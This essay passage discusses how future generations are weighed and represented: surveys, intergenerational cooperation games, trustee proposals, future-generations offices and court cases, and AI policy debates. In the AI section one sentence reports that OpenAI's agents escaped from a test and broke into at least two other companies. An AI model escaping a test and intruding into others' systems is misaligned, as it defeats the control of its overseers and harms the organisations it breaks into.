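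When people judge whole populations, they give suffering more weight than happiness. In one experiment, participants considered a hypothetical world where some people felt as if they were falling in love and the rest felt as if they were being tortured. On average, participants thought that about 75% had to be happy for the world to be better than nothing. When the happiness and suffering were mild and explicitly equal in intensity, the average fell to 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* cites a further result from Caviola's research, in which people on average wanted roughly 100 happy people for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world.

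The earlier example of 99 good lives and one bad one easily passes the first two tests and just fails the third. At a rate of 100 to 1, the bad life would slightly outweigh the 99 good ones, so the future would be slightly worse than no future. The answers may differ so widely because pressing the button makes people responsible for the suffering. If so, the public rejects the asymmetry as a view about which outcomes are better, but comes close to accepting it as a view about what we have reason to do.

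People also don't want as many happy lives as possible. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 Americans to choose between pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, with enough space and resources for everyone. Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but preferred one billion to ten billion, and their median ideal population was 1.5 million. When everyone was unhappy, they always preferred the smaller population. Together with Coleman's poster, this suggests that many people would like humanity to last for a very long time but would be content with a small population. The possibility of 10<sup>16</sup> future people would matter less to them than to a total utilitarian.

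In all these experiments, participants judged whether a world was better, not whether existing was better for the added person than never existing. Somebody who agrees with Broome that the unborn lose nothing can still give the addition of a happy person a 7. The results are therefore evidence that many people hold an impersonal view, but they don't help settle whether existing can be better for someone than never existing.

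### Taking from the next group

People can tell a researcher they care about future generations without giving anything up. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) tested what people do when caring requires a sacrifice. Five players share a pool of 100 units, and each can take up to 20. If they take 50 or fewer in total, the pool refills for another five players. If they take more, every later group gets nothing. After each round, there is an 80% chance of another round.

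When players decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of ten units, but the rest depleted the pools for later groups. Of the 18 pools that continued to a second group, only four were still full, and none was full by the fourth group. Hauser and colleagues then let the players vote, with everyone taking the median amount proposed, and all 20 pools survived to the end.

A vote would have saved most of the pools even if nobody had become more generous. If each player has a 68% chance of taking a fair share, all five do so only 15% of the time, but at least three do so 81% of the time. Voting also made people more generous, since no one had to worry that a greedier player would waste their sacrifice. Under the voting rule, 88% proposed a fair share, a rate that produces a majority for it 99% of the time.

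The vote had to bind everybody to work well. In another version, a vote among three players bound only those three, while the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues simulated long games from the players' actual decisions and found that 1.5% of the pools lasted for 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five. An agreement to pause that covered three AI companies and left two free to carry on would have the same weakness. Punishment is less effective than a binding vote. Lohse and Waichman (2020) tested it in a laboratory version of the game, described in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*. Groups seldom did enough for their successors unless members could punish one another, and even then they only partly succeeded.

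Players also care who comes next. *Ingroup favoritism and outgroup derogation in intergenerational cooperation* (2025) describes two experiments, with 1,393 and 1,781 participants, in which people made more sustainable choices if the beneficiaries would belong to their own group. This held both for groups the researchers had made up and for Japanese and Chinese nationals. In a survey on climate policy, *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences* (2024), participants gave less to generations that were socially more distant from them. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) reports that players usually left more if they had a 50% chance of playing in the next generation themselves. The effect disappeared when they could hear recordings of people chatting, perhaps because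 the noise made the group seem large and their own chance of benefiting small. If a cure for ageing gave people a good chance of living to 2300, that personal stake might likewise make them take more care over what the world will be like then.

The game is flawed as a model of extinction because no player had to decide whether there should be a next player. A player who finds the pool empty earns less, but she is a necessary person, meaning that she exists whatever earlier players choose. Her stake is ordinary, like that of a child alive today who will inherit our debts.

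### Giving the next group a voice

Hauser's voters protected the next group because most of them wanted to. In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) looked for a method that would work with less generous people. They divided 180 Japanese students into groups of three and arranged the groups in 12 chains of five. Each group had ten minutes to choose between sharing 3,600 and 2,700 yen. Taking the larger sum reduced both options by 900 yen for every later group in the chain. In seven of the chains, one member of each group had to negotiate on behalf of the later groups, although that member was still paid from the present group's money.

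Among groups without a representative, 28% chose the smaller sum, compared with 60% of groups with one. The representatives also seem to have persuaded others, because 54% of their fellow members favoured the smaller sum, compared with 28% of students in groups that had no representative. Having a representative made the most difference in groups with less considerate members. A questionnaire identified the students who generally cared about other people's results as well as their own. Among groups with at least one member who did not, none of the nine without a representative chose the smaller sum, compared with 13 of the 21 with one. Where all three members were considerate, the representative made no clear difference.

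Three in ten of the representatives whose final opinion the researchers could identify still favoured the larger sum. Unlike Arrhenius's guardian angels, who have no interests except their clients', these students each stood to gain 300 yen by letting their clients down.

The evidence is also thinner than 60 groups might suggest, because every group after the first in each chain could see what its predecessors had chosen. Among the first groups, five of the seven with a representative chose the smaller sum, compared with one of the five without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the risk is extinction, choosing well most of the time isn't enough, since a single failure ends the chain. Only one of the seven chains with representatives made the sustainable choice all five times. Kamijo and colleagues add that Japanese students may have felt pressure to please the professors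 running the experiment, and that the students could see the later groups in the waiting room.

Later studies have had mixed results. *Intergenerational sustainability is enhanced by taking the perspective of future generations* (Shahen, Kotani and Saijo, 2021) adapted the game for one person. Players imagined belonging to the next generation, wrote a request to the present one, and then made the real decision. This made them 15.8% more likely to choose the sustainable option, according to a review in *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* (Kuo, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The same review cites an experiment in Bangladesh in which representatives had a significant effect on villagers but little on city dwellers, and another study in which imagining future people did not increase donations to environmental groups.

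Japanese towns have tried the method on real policies. Some residents play people of the future, others speak for the present, and the two sides work out a plan together. *Reconciling intergenerational conflicts with imaginary future generations* (Hara, Yoshioka and colleagues, 2017) describes an early exercise in the town of Yahaba. Kuo and colleagues' review covers later workshops on water, waste and town planning, in which taking the future's side turned people's attention to longer-term problems. In a large survey, taking the future's side also made respondents more willing to accept higher water rates. That result is more impressive than a bold vision for 2050, because writing a vision requires no sacrifice.

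Kuo and colleagues ran an experiment in Taiwan in 2021, with 950 valid responses. Half the participants answered five questions about the lives of future people and then took on the role of one of them. This raised the probability of choosing a carbon tax over a scheme without one by 11%, but nobody had to pay the tax, and participants could probably guess which answer the researchers hoped for. Most of these studies also measure a choice made minutes or hours after people take on the role, while a permanent office for future generations would have to sustain the effect for years.

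### What small sacrifices prove

Matthew Barnett, who has criticised the case for delaying AI, thinks people's spending shows that they give little weight to the far future. He argues that if parents valued humanity's long-term survival far more than their own lives, they would pass most of their income on to their descendants or to humanity as a whole. Instead, they spend most of it on themselves and their children and give a small part to charity. Barnett accepts that people want humanity to continue, but doubts that they want this much more than they want to stay alive. If he is right, faster AI development is easy to justify to the living unless it has a high chance of killing everyone.

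The main reply is that saving money does almost nothing to keep humanity alive, so people who care a great deal about survival have no reason to do it. Suppose that eight billion people could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point if each paid $1,000. One person's payment reduces it by about one part in 800 billion. Someone who would give a million dollars to guarantee that humanity goes on should value that reduction at roughly a ten-thousandth of a cent. She will keep the $1,000, and her bank account will look the same as that of someone who doesn't care at all. But she should vote for a law that makes everybody pay, because a full percentage point is worth $10,000 to her. Hauser's game shows a milder version of this, since people who wouldn't restrain themselves alone did so once a vote bound the others.

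The reply works less well for what people leave to their own families, because money in a will reaches the grandchildren whether or not anyone else contributes. Small bequests are still weak evidence of how people view extinction. Parents may expect their descendants to be richer than they are, and a person can think a great-grandchild needs no more money while caring very much whether she is born.

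Barnett's critic is too confident that the result would be predictable if people could vote on accepting a significantly higher risk of extinction in exchange for a few extra years of life. Coleman's participants ranked healthcare well above preventing extinction, and a treatment for ageing is healthcare. To apply Bostrom's model, we need to know how many expected years of life people would give up for the sake of those who come later. If they would give up a tenth, they should wait 11 years instead of eight months in the earlier example, but we can't infer from savings or rankings whether they would.

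Surveying living people about how they weigh future people would help predict how they would vote and what sort of proxies they would make for the unborn, but it wouldn't show what the unborn have at stake. A poll of Swedes could have predicted their vote on the reactor at Barsebäck, but finding out what the Danes stood to lose would have required studying the likely fallout over Copenhagen. No similar study is possible for Noor, who might never be born, because Bykvist and Arrhenius would agree on every fact about the life she would have and still disagree about whether she loses anything by never having it.

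## Trustees, public offices and courts that speak for future generations

Anyone who spoke for Noor would have to take a side in that disagreement. People who don't exist yet can't choose a representative, tell her what they want or dismiss her if she neglects them. Several countries have nevertheless appointed someone to represent future generations, and judges in others have let children sue on their behalf.

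Someone who speaks for future people may not be their representative at all. In *Enfranchising the future*, Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey start from Hanna Pitkin's definition of representing people as making them present in some sense when they aren't literally there. When Congress passes a law, we say that the American people have acted, because they elected its members and can vote them out. But if a guardian turns down an offer for a child's house, we don't say that the child turned it down. Those who speak for future people are more like the guardian.

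The kind of representation future generations need depends on why we want them represented. If the aim is to treat them justly, a guardian who gets results is enough, and Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, accepts that an advisory commission would do if it worked as well as a vote. But if the aim is democratic legitimacy, future people should have a share of power even if it does them little good. Anyone who applies the proportionality principle to the unborn is making this more demanding claim.

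### Lawyers for people not yet born

In a passage that Tännsjö quotes, the philosophers Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren pointed out in 1983 that lawyers and trustees often represent the dead, or unborn descendants for whom somebody has set up a trust. They thought legislators could represent future generations in the same way. Legal Planet's *Appointing Guardians to Represent Future Generations* (2016) cites a section of California's civil procedure code that lets a court appoint someone to represent people "not in being" who may one day have an interest in a property. Suppose a woman leaves her house to her daughter for life and then to any grandchildren. If the daughter wants to sell it before she has children, the grandchildren's representative can object that the sale would cheat them.

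Tännsjö's objection to reserved seats, that no constituency could hold such legislators responsible, applies here too. The grandchildren can't hold their representative responsible either, but she answers to a judge who can replace her, and the will sets out what they are entitled to. So a representative doesn't need to be controlled by her constituents if someone else controls her and the terms are clear. In politics, neither condition holds, because no will settles what the living owe the people of 2190, and every judge or legislator who might supervise the representative is one of the living.

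Tännsjö also thinks the non-identity problem undermines the model, because however a representative voted, she could claim to have served whoever comes to exist. Rose probably has the best answer, which is that the representative represents whoever will live in 2190, not particular individuals.

The model fails for extinction. The grandchildren's representative protects their share of the house in case they are born, but she can't object if the daughter decides not to have children. The house then goes to someone else, and nobody thinks the representative has failed. A legislator with the same duties could defend future people against debt, pollution or oppression, but couldn't object to an extinction that would prevent them from ever existing.

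### Deciding what is good for them

Future people can't instruct or contradict their representative, so she has to use her own judgment. Some judgments are easy, because future people will need clean air, safe water and nutritious food whatever else they want. But Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey expect each generation to have its own view of how to share the costs of climate policy across time, and the members of one generation will disagree among themselves. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey also report a warning from the political theorist Anja Karnein that people who claim to speak for the unborn may use them to advance their own agenda.

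Even a sincere representative may be paternalistic. In *Who Should Decide?*, Bengtson (2020) describes a country that requires everyone born after 1 January 2025 to do a year of military service at 19. The country has enough soldiers, but its citizens think the discipline will be good for people who might otherwise choose to do something else. Bengtson argues that the citizens wrong these later people in two ways, by overriding their judgment for their own good and by leaving them out of a decision that binds them. Appointing a representative might remedy the exclusion, but it would hardly remedy the paternalism, because she too would have to decide what is good for people she can't ask.

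Rose thinks this is unavoidable and recommends "reflective paternalism", which means admitting that we shape later people's lives and trying to leave them able to govern themselves. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law, including the constitution, to lapse after 19 years so that no generation would bind the next. Rose replies that people need stable institutions to govern themselves, and that a generation free of all inherited rules could also bind its successors as it liked.

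Bengtson excludes the unborn from democratic citizenship. If democracy is valuable because it lets people live together as equals, it is for people who can talk to one another and adjust to what the others do. We can't do either with the people of 2190. This is a fair reason not to treat them as fellow citizens, but we can harm people we will never talk to, so how carefully we should treat them is a separate question.

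Fritsch (2023), in *Why Democrats Should Be Committed to Future Generations*, reaches the opposite conclusion from another idea of equality. Democrats agree to take turns in power, so a majority that rigs an election to stay in office breaks the agreement. Fritsch argues that generations also take turns holding institutions, and that because each received them from others, it must pass them on. On this view, a generation that ended humanity would resemble a party that made its own term the last. But the comparison works only if somebody was waiting for a turn, since otherwise nobody is cheated. Bykvist and Arrhenius disagree about whether Noor is waiting.

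### Giving future people's votes to the electorate

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give the power of people who can't vote to whoever is most likely to take correct account of their interests. They would spread children's share over all voters rather than give it to parents, who know what their own child needs this year but have no special insight into children's long-term political interests. They find the case for doing this even stronger with future generations. Only people who have no children and are too old to have any lack a direct genetic interest in posterity, and designing institutions as if those people had no moral interest in it either would be insulting and perhaps self-fulfilling.

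Arrhenius (2021) complains that Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't explain why the electorate would be an appropriate trustee. They do give one reason, but it shows only that most voters care to some extent about posterity. It doesn't show that voters are the most likely to get posterity's interests right, which is the test Brighouse and Fleurbaey themselves set.

The proposal may also change nothing. In an earlier example, eight billion living people had 40 votes each and future people had 5,600 billion votes between them. Dividing those 5,600 billion votes evenly among the living gives each person another 700. If each person casts all 740 votes the way they would have cast the original 40, every result stays the same.

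The extra votes matter only if people cast them differently from their own. Suppose again that the living could each gain five years by becoming the last generation. Each would have five votes of her own and 700 in trust. If everyone cast the five selfishly, humanity would continue if a bare majority of voters (50.4%) cast the 700 honestly, but that majority would be voting against five more years of life for themselves.

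### Choosing a trustee

Several other groups could hold some or all of this power.

| Trustee | Knowledge of future interests | Motive to protect them | Who can remove the trustee |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | Ordinary | Mixed with their own interests | Nobody |
| Parents | Good, for their own children | Strong for a generation or two | Nobody |
| The young | Ordinary | Strong for their own lifetimes | Nobody |
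| Members in reserved seats | Can call on experts | Depends on who elects them | Living voters |
| Appointed commissioner | Has expert staff | Can be a condition of appointment | Usually parliament |
| Randomly chosen assembly | Learns from witnesses | Ordinary, but with no election to win | Nobody, though terms are short |
| Judges | Depends on the evidence in each case | Duty to apply the law | Hardly anyone |

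Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, argues that a person's vote should count for less as she ages. Angell reasons that policies in a modern state are so closely connected that a parliament's decisions affect everybody to about the same degree in any one year. A voter's stake therefore depends mainly on how many years she will live with the results. Parliaments change every few years, but new ones find many old laws hard to undo, so this difference between voters still matters. Angell claims only a presumption in favour of such weights, because the number of years is an imperfect measure of a person's stake.

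Age-weighted votes might make decisions about extinction risk more cautious, because the young have the most years to lose and can wait longest for safer technology. But they would be protecting their own next sixty years rather than future generations. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey mention a similar doubt about climate policy, that young people may prefer adapting to a warmer world, which helps them soon, over cutting emissions, which mostly helps people born later.

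Reserved seats would give some members of parliament the specific task of looking further ahead. Andrew Dobson proposed in 1996 that environmental campaigners should elect some members on behalf of future people. Ekeli, in *Electoral Design, Sub-Majority Rules, and Representation for Future Generations*, calls this the restricted franchise model. Its voters would be well motivated, but Ekeli objects that their views about what future people need are too narrow. He would instead give every citizen a second ballot to fill 5% of the seats from parties that exist only to protect future generations. This resembles Brighouse and Fleurbaey's idea, except that citizens would cast the vote they hold in trust on a separate ballot.

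Five per cent of the seats would give the special members little voting power. In a parliament of 200, the ten of them could defeat a bill only if between 96 and 100 of the other 190 members supported it. Ekeli would therefore also let a qualified majority of them delay a law for two years or until the next election if they thought it would harm future people. But living voters would elect these members, so the party that asked for the smallest sacrifices might do best. Judges would also have to decide which parties qualified, and Zwarthoed thinks this may give courts too much power.

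Jane Mansbridge writes that we can keep representatives honest by threatening to remove them, or we can choose people who already want to do the job well, as we try to do with judges and nannies. A commissioner for future generations doesn't face election, so only the second method is available, and it depends on appointing the right person. A randomly chosen assembly avoids both elections and appointments. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, would model one on the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could veto laws to protect the common people. He thinks ordinary citizens today are more likely than members of a special commission to resemble ordinary citizens of the future.

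Karsten Klint Jensen objects to all these schemes on the grounds that living people will choose bad trustees if they don't care enough about future people, and won't need trustees if they do. He names the objection after Baron Münchhausen, who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Zwarthoed answers that having a representative in the room can change what people care about, and Kamijo's experiment with Japanese students gave this some support. A simpler answer is that people who care about something can still forget it when they are busy or tempted, and often make arrangements in advance because they know this. Such arrangements can prevent neglect, but they wouldn't help with voters who had thought about extinction and decided to risk it.

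### Offices in Israel, Hungary, Finland and Wales

Israel's parliament, the Knesset, set up a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. An ad hoc parliamentary committee chose the commissioner, Shlomo Shoham, who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution and law committee. According to FDSD's *Knesset Commission for Future Generations* (2017), Shoham could examine any bill that might harm future generations, demand information and attach an opinion. The commission could also initiate bills, according to a World Future Council paper (2016).

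The Israeli commission's strongest power was probably its ability to delay bills, since it had a right to enough time to prepare its opinions. In a busy parliament, a delayed bill may never pass. NCSDs' *National Commission for Future Generations* reports that the World Future Council regards this power as an informal veto. But the Knesset controlled the commission and closed it in 2006, after a single term.

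*Four Branches Model of Government* (Tremmel, 2021) would instead let such offices propose laws but not delay or prevent them, so that elected members keep the final say. This seems right for pensions or schools, because a parliament that rejects a good proposal can adopt it later. But after extinction there would be no parliament to correct the mistake, so a trustee who wanted to prevent it would need the power to block laws far more than the power to propose them.

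Hungary's parliament created an ombudsman for future generations in 2007, and the lawyer Sándor Fülöp took office the next year. Zwarthoed notes that candidates for the post must have a law degree and an excellent academic record in environmental matters, and can't hold any other job or political office. Fülöp could investigate complaints and call on polluters to stop. In 2012, the government's new constitutional arrangements merged the separate ombudsmen into one office. His successors have been deputies who must persuade the chief ombudsman to use many of the powers Fülöp had.

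Finland's Committee for the Future has lasted much longer. Parliament set it up in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary members of parliament. Once in each electoral term, the government submits a report on the long-term future, and the committee's main duty is to prepare parliament's reply. It can't block anything. Parliaments may tolerate such offices for longer when the offices can't obstruct them, but four countries are too few to prove this.

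Wales has tried to combine a broad duty on public bodies with a commissioner who has modest powers. Under the Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015, public bodies must try to meet present needs without compromising the ability of future generations to meet theirs. The commissioner reviews how well they do this, and public bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations unless they have a good reason not to or address the matter another way. In 2019, the Welsh government cancelled a motorway around Newport that the commissioner, Sophie Howe, had opposed. The first minister cited cost and environmental damage, so Howe may have influenced the decision, but it is unclear how much.

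The duty is also hard to enforce. When campaigners used the Act to challenge a school closure, a High Court judge refused to let the case proceed, reasoning that the Act set general aims and gave individuals no rights. Wales's auditor general concluded in 2025 that the Act had changed how some public bodies worked but had not produced the system-wide change that legislators intended. This is about the best evidence of any such office's effects, but it is an auditors' judgment that does not measure what Wales would have done without the Act.

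### The United Nations and the European Union

In September 2024, United Nations member states adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to their Pact for the Future. The declaration is not legally binding. In it, governments promise to safeguard the needs and interests of future generations, take note of a plan for a special envoy to help carry out these promises, and agree to review progress at a high-level meeting in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. Such an envoy could advise governments but would have no vote.

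The European Union and its member states endorsed the Declaration (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils strategy to balance today's gains with future generations' needs*, 2026). In December 2024, Glenn Micallef became the first EU commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness, and his portfolio also covers youth, culture and sport. The Union adopted its first Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness on 5 March 2026. The European Commission's *Commission presents first ever Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* (2026) links the strategy to the Declaration. According to the European Youth Portal, the strategy contains 15 key actions and followed nearly a year of consultation, which included a citizens' panel.

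Micallef admitted that the hardest part was agreeing on what intergenerational fairness means, according to the European Policy Centre's *Glenn Micallef launches EU strategy to empower future generations*. The European Commission's resulting *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness* leans towards people who are already alive. It calls for sharing benefits and responsibilities fairly "across age groups", a phrase that doesn't cover people who haven't been born.

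*Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Mînzatu and Commissioner Micallef* refers to a chair for those not yet born or too young to speak for themselves. The remarks promise a "youth check" on new policies, which would help today's children but not people born in 2190. They also promise the use of foresight tools, which could take those later generations into account if officials looked far enough ahead. Campaigners had asked for a commissioner responsible for future generations, and JESC's *Intergenerational Fairness Strategy* calls the Commission's strategy a cautious first step.

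### Who went to court

Courts have gone further than parliaments, at least in what judges have written. Before a judge considers the merits of a case, the person bringing it must show standing, the right to sue, which usually means showing that the law or decision harms her personally. Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey trace a looser rule to India, where the Supreme Court let people sue on behalf of those too poor or badly informed to do so themselves. Once a court allows that, allowing suits for people who can't sue because they aren't born yet is a fairly short step.

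In *Oposa v. Factoran*, a group of children, with their parents, sued to make the Philippine government cancel logging licences. In 1993, the country's Supreme Court found "no difficulty" in ruling that they could sue for themselves, their own generation and those to come. The ruling let the case go ahead but did not cancel any licences. In 2010, the court adopted rules that let any Filipino citizen bring an environmental case on behalf of generations yet unborn. Marvic Leonen, one of the court's judges, warned in 2015 that such suits could prevent other people from making their own arguments later, and that no one can determine the true interests of the unborn.

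Under a theory of Andrew Rehfeld's that Gonzalez-Ricoy and Rey discuss, these children did represent the unborn, because the audience they had to persuade accepted them as representatives. The theory describes well how standing works but can't justify it, since a court could also accept an unsuitable representative. Karnein thinks there must be a further standard for choosing one.

Other famous cases depended less on the unborn. In 1997, Chile's Supreme Court stopped a $350 million logging project because it read the constitutional right to an unpolluted environment as protecting present and future generations. In 2015, a court in The Hague ruled for a foundation called Urgenda and ordered the Dutch government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% by the end of 2020. Urgenda's statutes commit it to "a more sustainable society", and Dutch law lets organisations sue for the interests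 they exist to promote. When the government appealed, the judges saw no need to decide whether Urgenda could also speak for future generations, because climate change would harm Dutch people already alive.

The ruling with perhaps the clearest effect on policy is the German Constitutional Court's 2021 decision in *Neubauer*. The court held that a climate law was partly unconstitutional because the law left too much of the emissions cutting until after 2030, when drastic cuts might severely restrict people's freedom. The German constitution requires the state to protect the natural foundations of life with future generations in mind. But the judges held that unborn people have no fundamental rights that anyone can assert in court, and that the young people who had complained were defending their own future freedom. The court also turned away environmental associations that wanted to act as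 advocates for nature. Parliament responded within months, raising the target for cutting emissions by 2030 from 55% to 65% and moving the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045.

The International Court of Justice issued its opinion on climate change in July 2025 at the request of the UN General Assembly, so nobody needed standing. Ninety-six states and eleven international organisations took part in the hearings, but none took part as the representative of future generations. The judges described present generations as trustees who must preserve dignified living conditions and pass them on, and advised that states should take future generations' interests into account when they carry out their climate obligations. Before the opinion, Peter Lawrence and Lukas Köhler had suggested that a Pacific island state could sue a major polluter at the same court on behalf of its own future citizens.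 The state would have standing, but living voters would elect the government acting for those future citizens.

Courts can protect future people without being their trustee. In *The Interests of Posterity in the Constitutional Scheme*, Wight sees no reason in principle why the US constitutional guarantee of equal protection could not help posterity, since electoral competition makes it easier for the living to exploit their successors. But judges can't act until someone brings a case.

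### Protecting conditions, not existence

Most of these texts concern the state of the world that future people will inherit. Norway's constitution requires the state to safeguard natural resources for them. Argentina's requires production to meet present needs without compromising those of future generations, and the Welsh Act has almost the same wording. All of these provisions assume that future generations will exist. If humanity died out in 2040, there would be nobody in 2190 whose needs we had compromised.

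No one who drafted these texts wanted to permit extinction, but the texts occasionally make explicit their assumption that future generations will exist. The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group of legal experts adopted in 2023, define future generations as those that "do not yet exist but will exist". The experts added that nothing in the principles gives an embryo or foetus a right to be born, or obliges anyone to give birth. They had a good reason to add this, since it protects women's control over their own bodies. The effect is that future people have claims if they come to exist, but no claim to be brought into existence.

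The clearest exception is a declaration on responsibilities towards future generations, which the members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted in 1997. Under its third article, present generations "should strive to ensure the maintenance and perpetuation of humankind". Perpetuating humankind requires new people, so the article covers extinction. But the duty is to keep humanity going, and it isn't owed to Noor or anyone else who might be born. Frick could accept the article and still deny that the unborn have anything at stake.

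The International Court of Justice dealt more directly with the end of humanity in 1996, when it considered the General Assembly's question of whether it is ever lawful to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The judges recognised that these weapons could destroy all civilisation and the planet's entire ecosystem, and that the environment matters to the health of unborn generations. But the court declined, by its president's casting vote, to decide whether a state whose survival was at stake could lawfully use them in extreme self-defence, even though doing so could put everyone else's survival at risk.

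A commissioner with an ordinary mandate could oppose many risks of extinction. Nobody knows in advance whether a war or an engineered disease would kill everyone or leave survivors in a ruined world, and the survivors' children would be future people in anyone's sense. She could also point to children who will be born before the disaster. But under most of these texts she couldn't count the loss of the centuries humanity would otherwise have had. If the living found a painless way to become the last generation and gain five years of life each, the Welsh commissioner could not point to any future person whose needs they had compromised under the Act. A legislature that wanted her to object would have to give her a duty to see that humanity continues, and decide how much the living must give up for it.

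## Who speaks for future generations in decisions about AI

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in the United States, but their plan gives nobody the duty to speak for future generations. The ban would cover any AI system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, and any system capable of disempowering humanity. Work on other advanced systems would stop until a new federal agency had written safety rules. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, a board of AI experts would advise the agency, but Sanders and Casar don't propose a member to represent future generations.

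In the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders says that the future of humanity can't be left to a few technology tycoons, and that Americans and "people throughout the world must determine that future". He is referring to people alive now. In December, he told the Senate that AI threatens the "very future existence of the human race", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). That goes further than Casar's worry about the security, freedom and lives of Americans, but one can fear for the human race, as Frick does, without thinking that the unborn lose anything if it ends. Sanders's words fit a duty to keep humanity going better than they fit giving votes to people who might be born.

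The ban would be permanent, so it would also make a choice for people who can't be consulted because they aren't born yet. If researchers learned in 2150 how to build a safe superintelligence that could cure most diseases, the ban would forbid them to build it. But a later Congress could repeal the ban, whereas extinction would be irreversible.

### Appeals to "everyone" and "society"

People inside AI companies mostly speak for the living too. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun our ability to understand or control the results. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for a coordinated slowdown. They write that industry, government and society may need to "buy time" and that AI could bring a "dramatically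 better future". They don't mention people not yet born, and their reasons would be just as strong if humanity were certain to die out in 2150.

OpenAI endorsed the letter. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company as saying that the core of its mission is to make sure that AI "benefits everyone". It is unclear whether "everyone" includes Noor. If it means everyone who will ever live, a company that oppressed people in 2190 would break its promise to them. But a company that caused extinction in 2040 would break it only to people born by then, because nobody would be born later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a more immediate concern from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. After OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into at least two other companies, he said that AI development might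 have to slow down so that society has time to "harden".

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes the stakes mainly in terms of patients. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Patients lose most from a delay, yet Amodei argues for slowing down, which makes his case for caution more persuasive. He adds that "society must have a say" in how people use the technology, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public debate.

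Amodei comes closest to a claim about the long future in an earlier essay, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which compares humanity to an adolescent who has to survive a dangerous stage to reach adulthood. The comparison suggests that most of humanity's life lies ahead, which was Parfit's reason for thinking extinction so much worse than a war that leaves survivors. But it treats humanity as a single individual with one life to lose, and leaves open whether each possible person has a stake.

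*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a slower pace for the whole industry. None of these gives anyone the role of speaking for future generations. An evaluator who caught a dangerous system would still protect them by protecting people alive today. A separate representative would make a difference only if the living knew about a danger and wanted to accept it, since an evaluator could then report the danger accurately and have nothing to add.

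Some well-known public statements are just as brief about the future. In 2023, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks, such as pandemics and nuclear war", according to Ethics Unwrapped. Pandemics and wars usually leave survivors, so the comparison stresses the deaths and leaves out what Parfit thought was the larger part of the loss. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, later called for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed the call, according to the Center for AI Safety. The safety condition protects future people too, but only people alive now can give or withhold public buy-in. The buy-in condition would stop a company from risking people's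 lives against their will, but it wouldn't stop a public that was willing to take the risk.

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI systems. These laws rely largely on published safety plans and reports of serious incidents. In a September 2026 letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website, the lawmakers who led the work on the three laws urge AI companies to slow down together. They say such coordination is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe, so even they don't think their laws are enough. The dangers they describe, to digital infrastructure and the systems that keep society running, would affect people who are already alive.

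None of this is obviously a failing. A Politico poll cited in Giella (2026), *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, found that about two in three Americans see at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. A politician who can appeal to voters' fear for their own lives doesn't need an argument about people living in 2190. Shulman and Thornley would approve, since they think governments should base their policy on the harm catastrophes would do to present citizens.

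A company would also make a poor trustee for the unborn. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may be entirely sincere, as Karpf grants for the sake of argument, but founders and investors have much more money at stake than the 300 yen for which some of Kamijo's student representatives let later groups down.

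### Why a large future supports both caution and haste

People who give weight to future generations still disagree about how fast to build AI. One argument for building it quickly is that a wonderful future should begin as early as possible. If AI would let a trillion people live in comfort, each year of delay seems to mean a trillion fewer years of good life.

This argument gets weaker the larger the future is, because a delay then matters less compared with the risk. If humanity could last a billion years, waiting ten years to launch a superintelligence would give up one part in 100 million of that time, so the wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than one chance in 100 million. Bostrom made this point in "Astronomical Waste" (2003), calculating that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk by one percentage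 point. Even if humanity had only 10,000 years left, a ten-year wait would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Only people alive today have a strong reason to hurry, because they may die during the wait.

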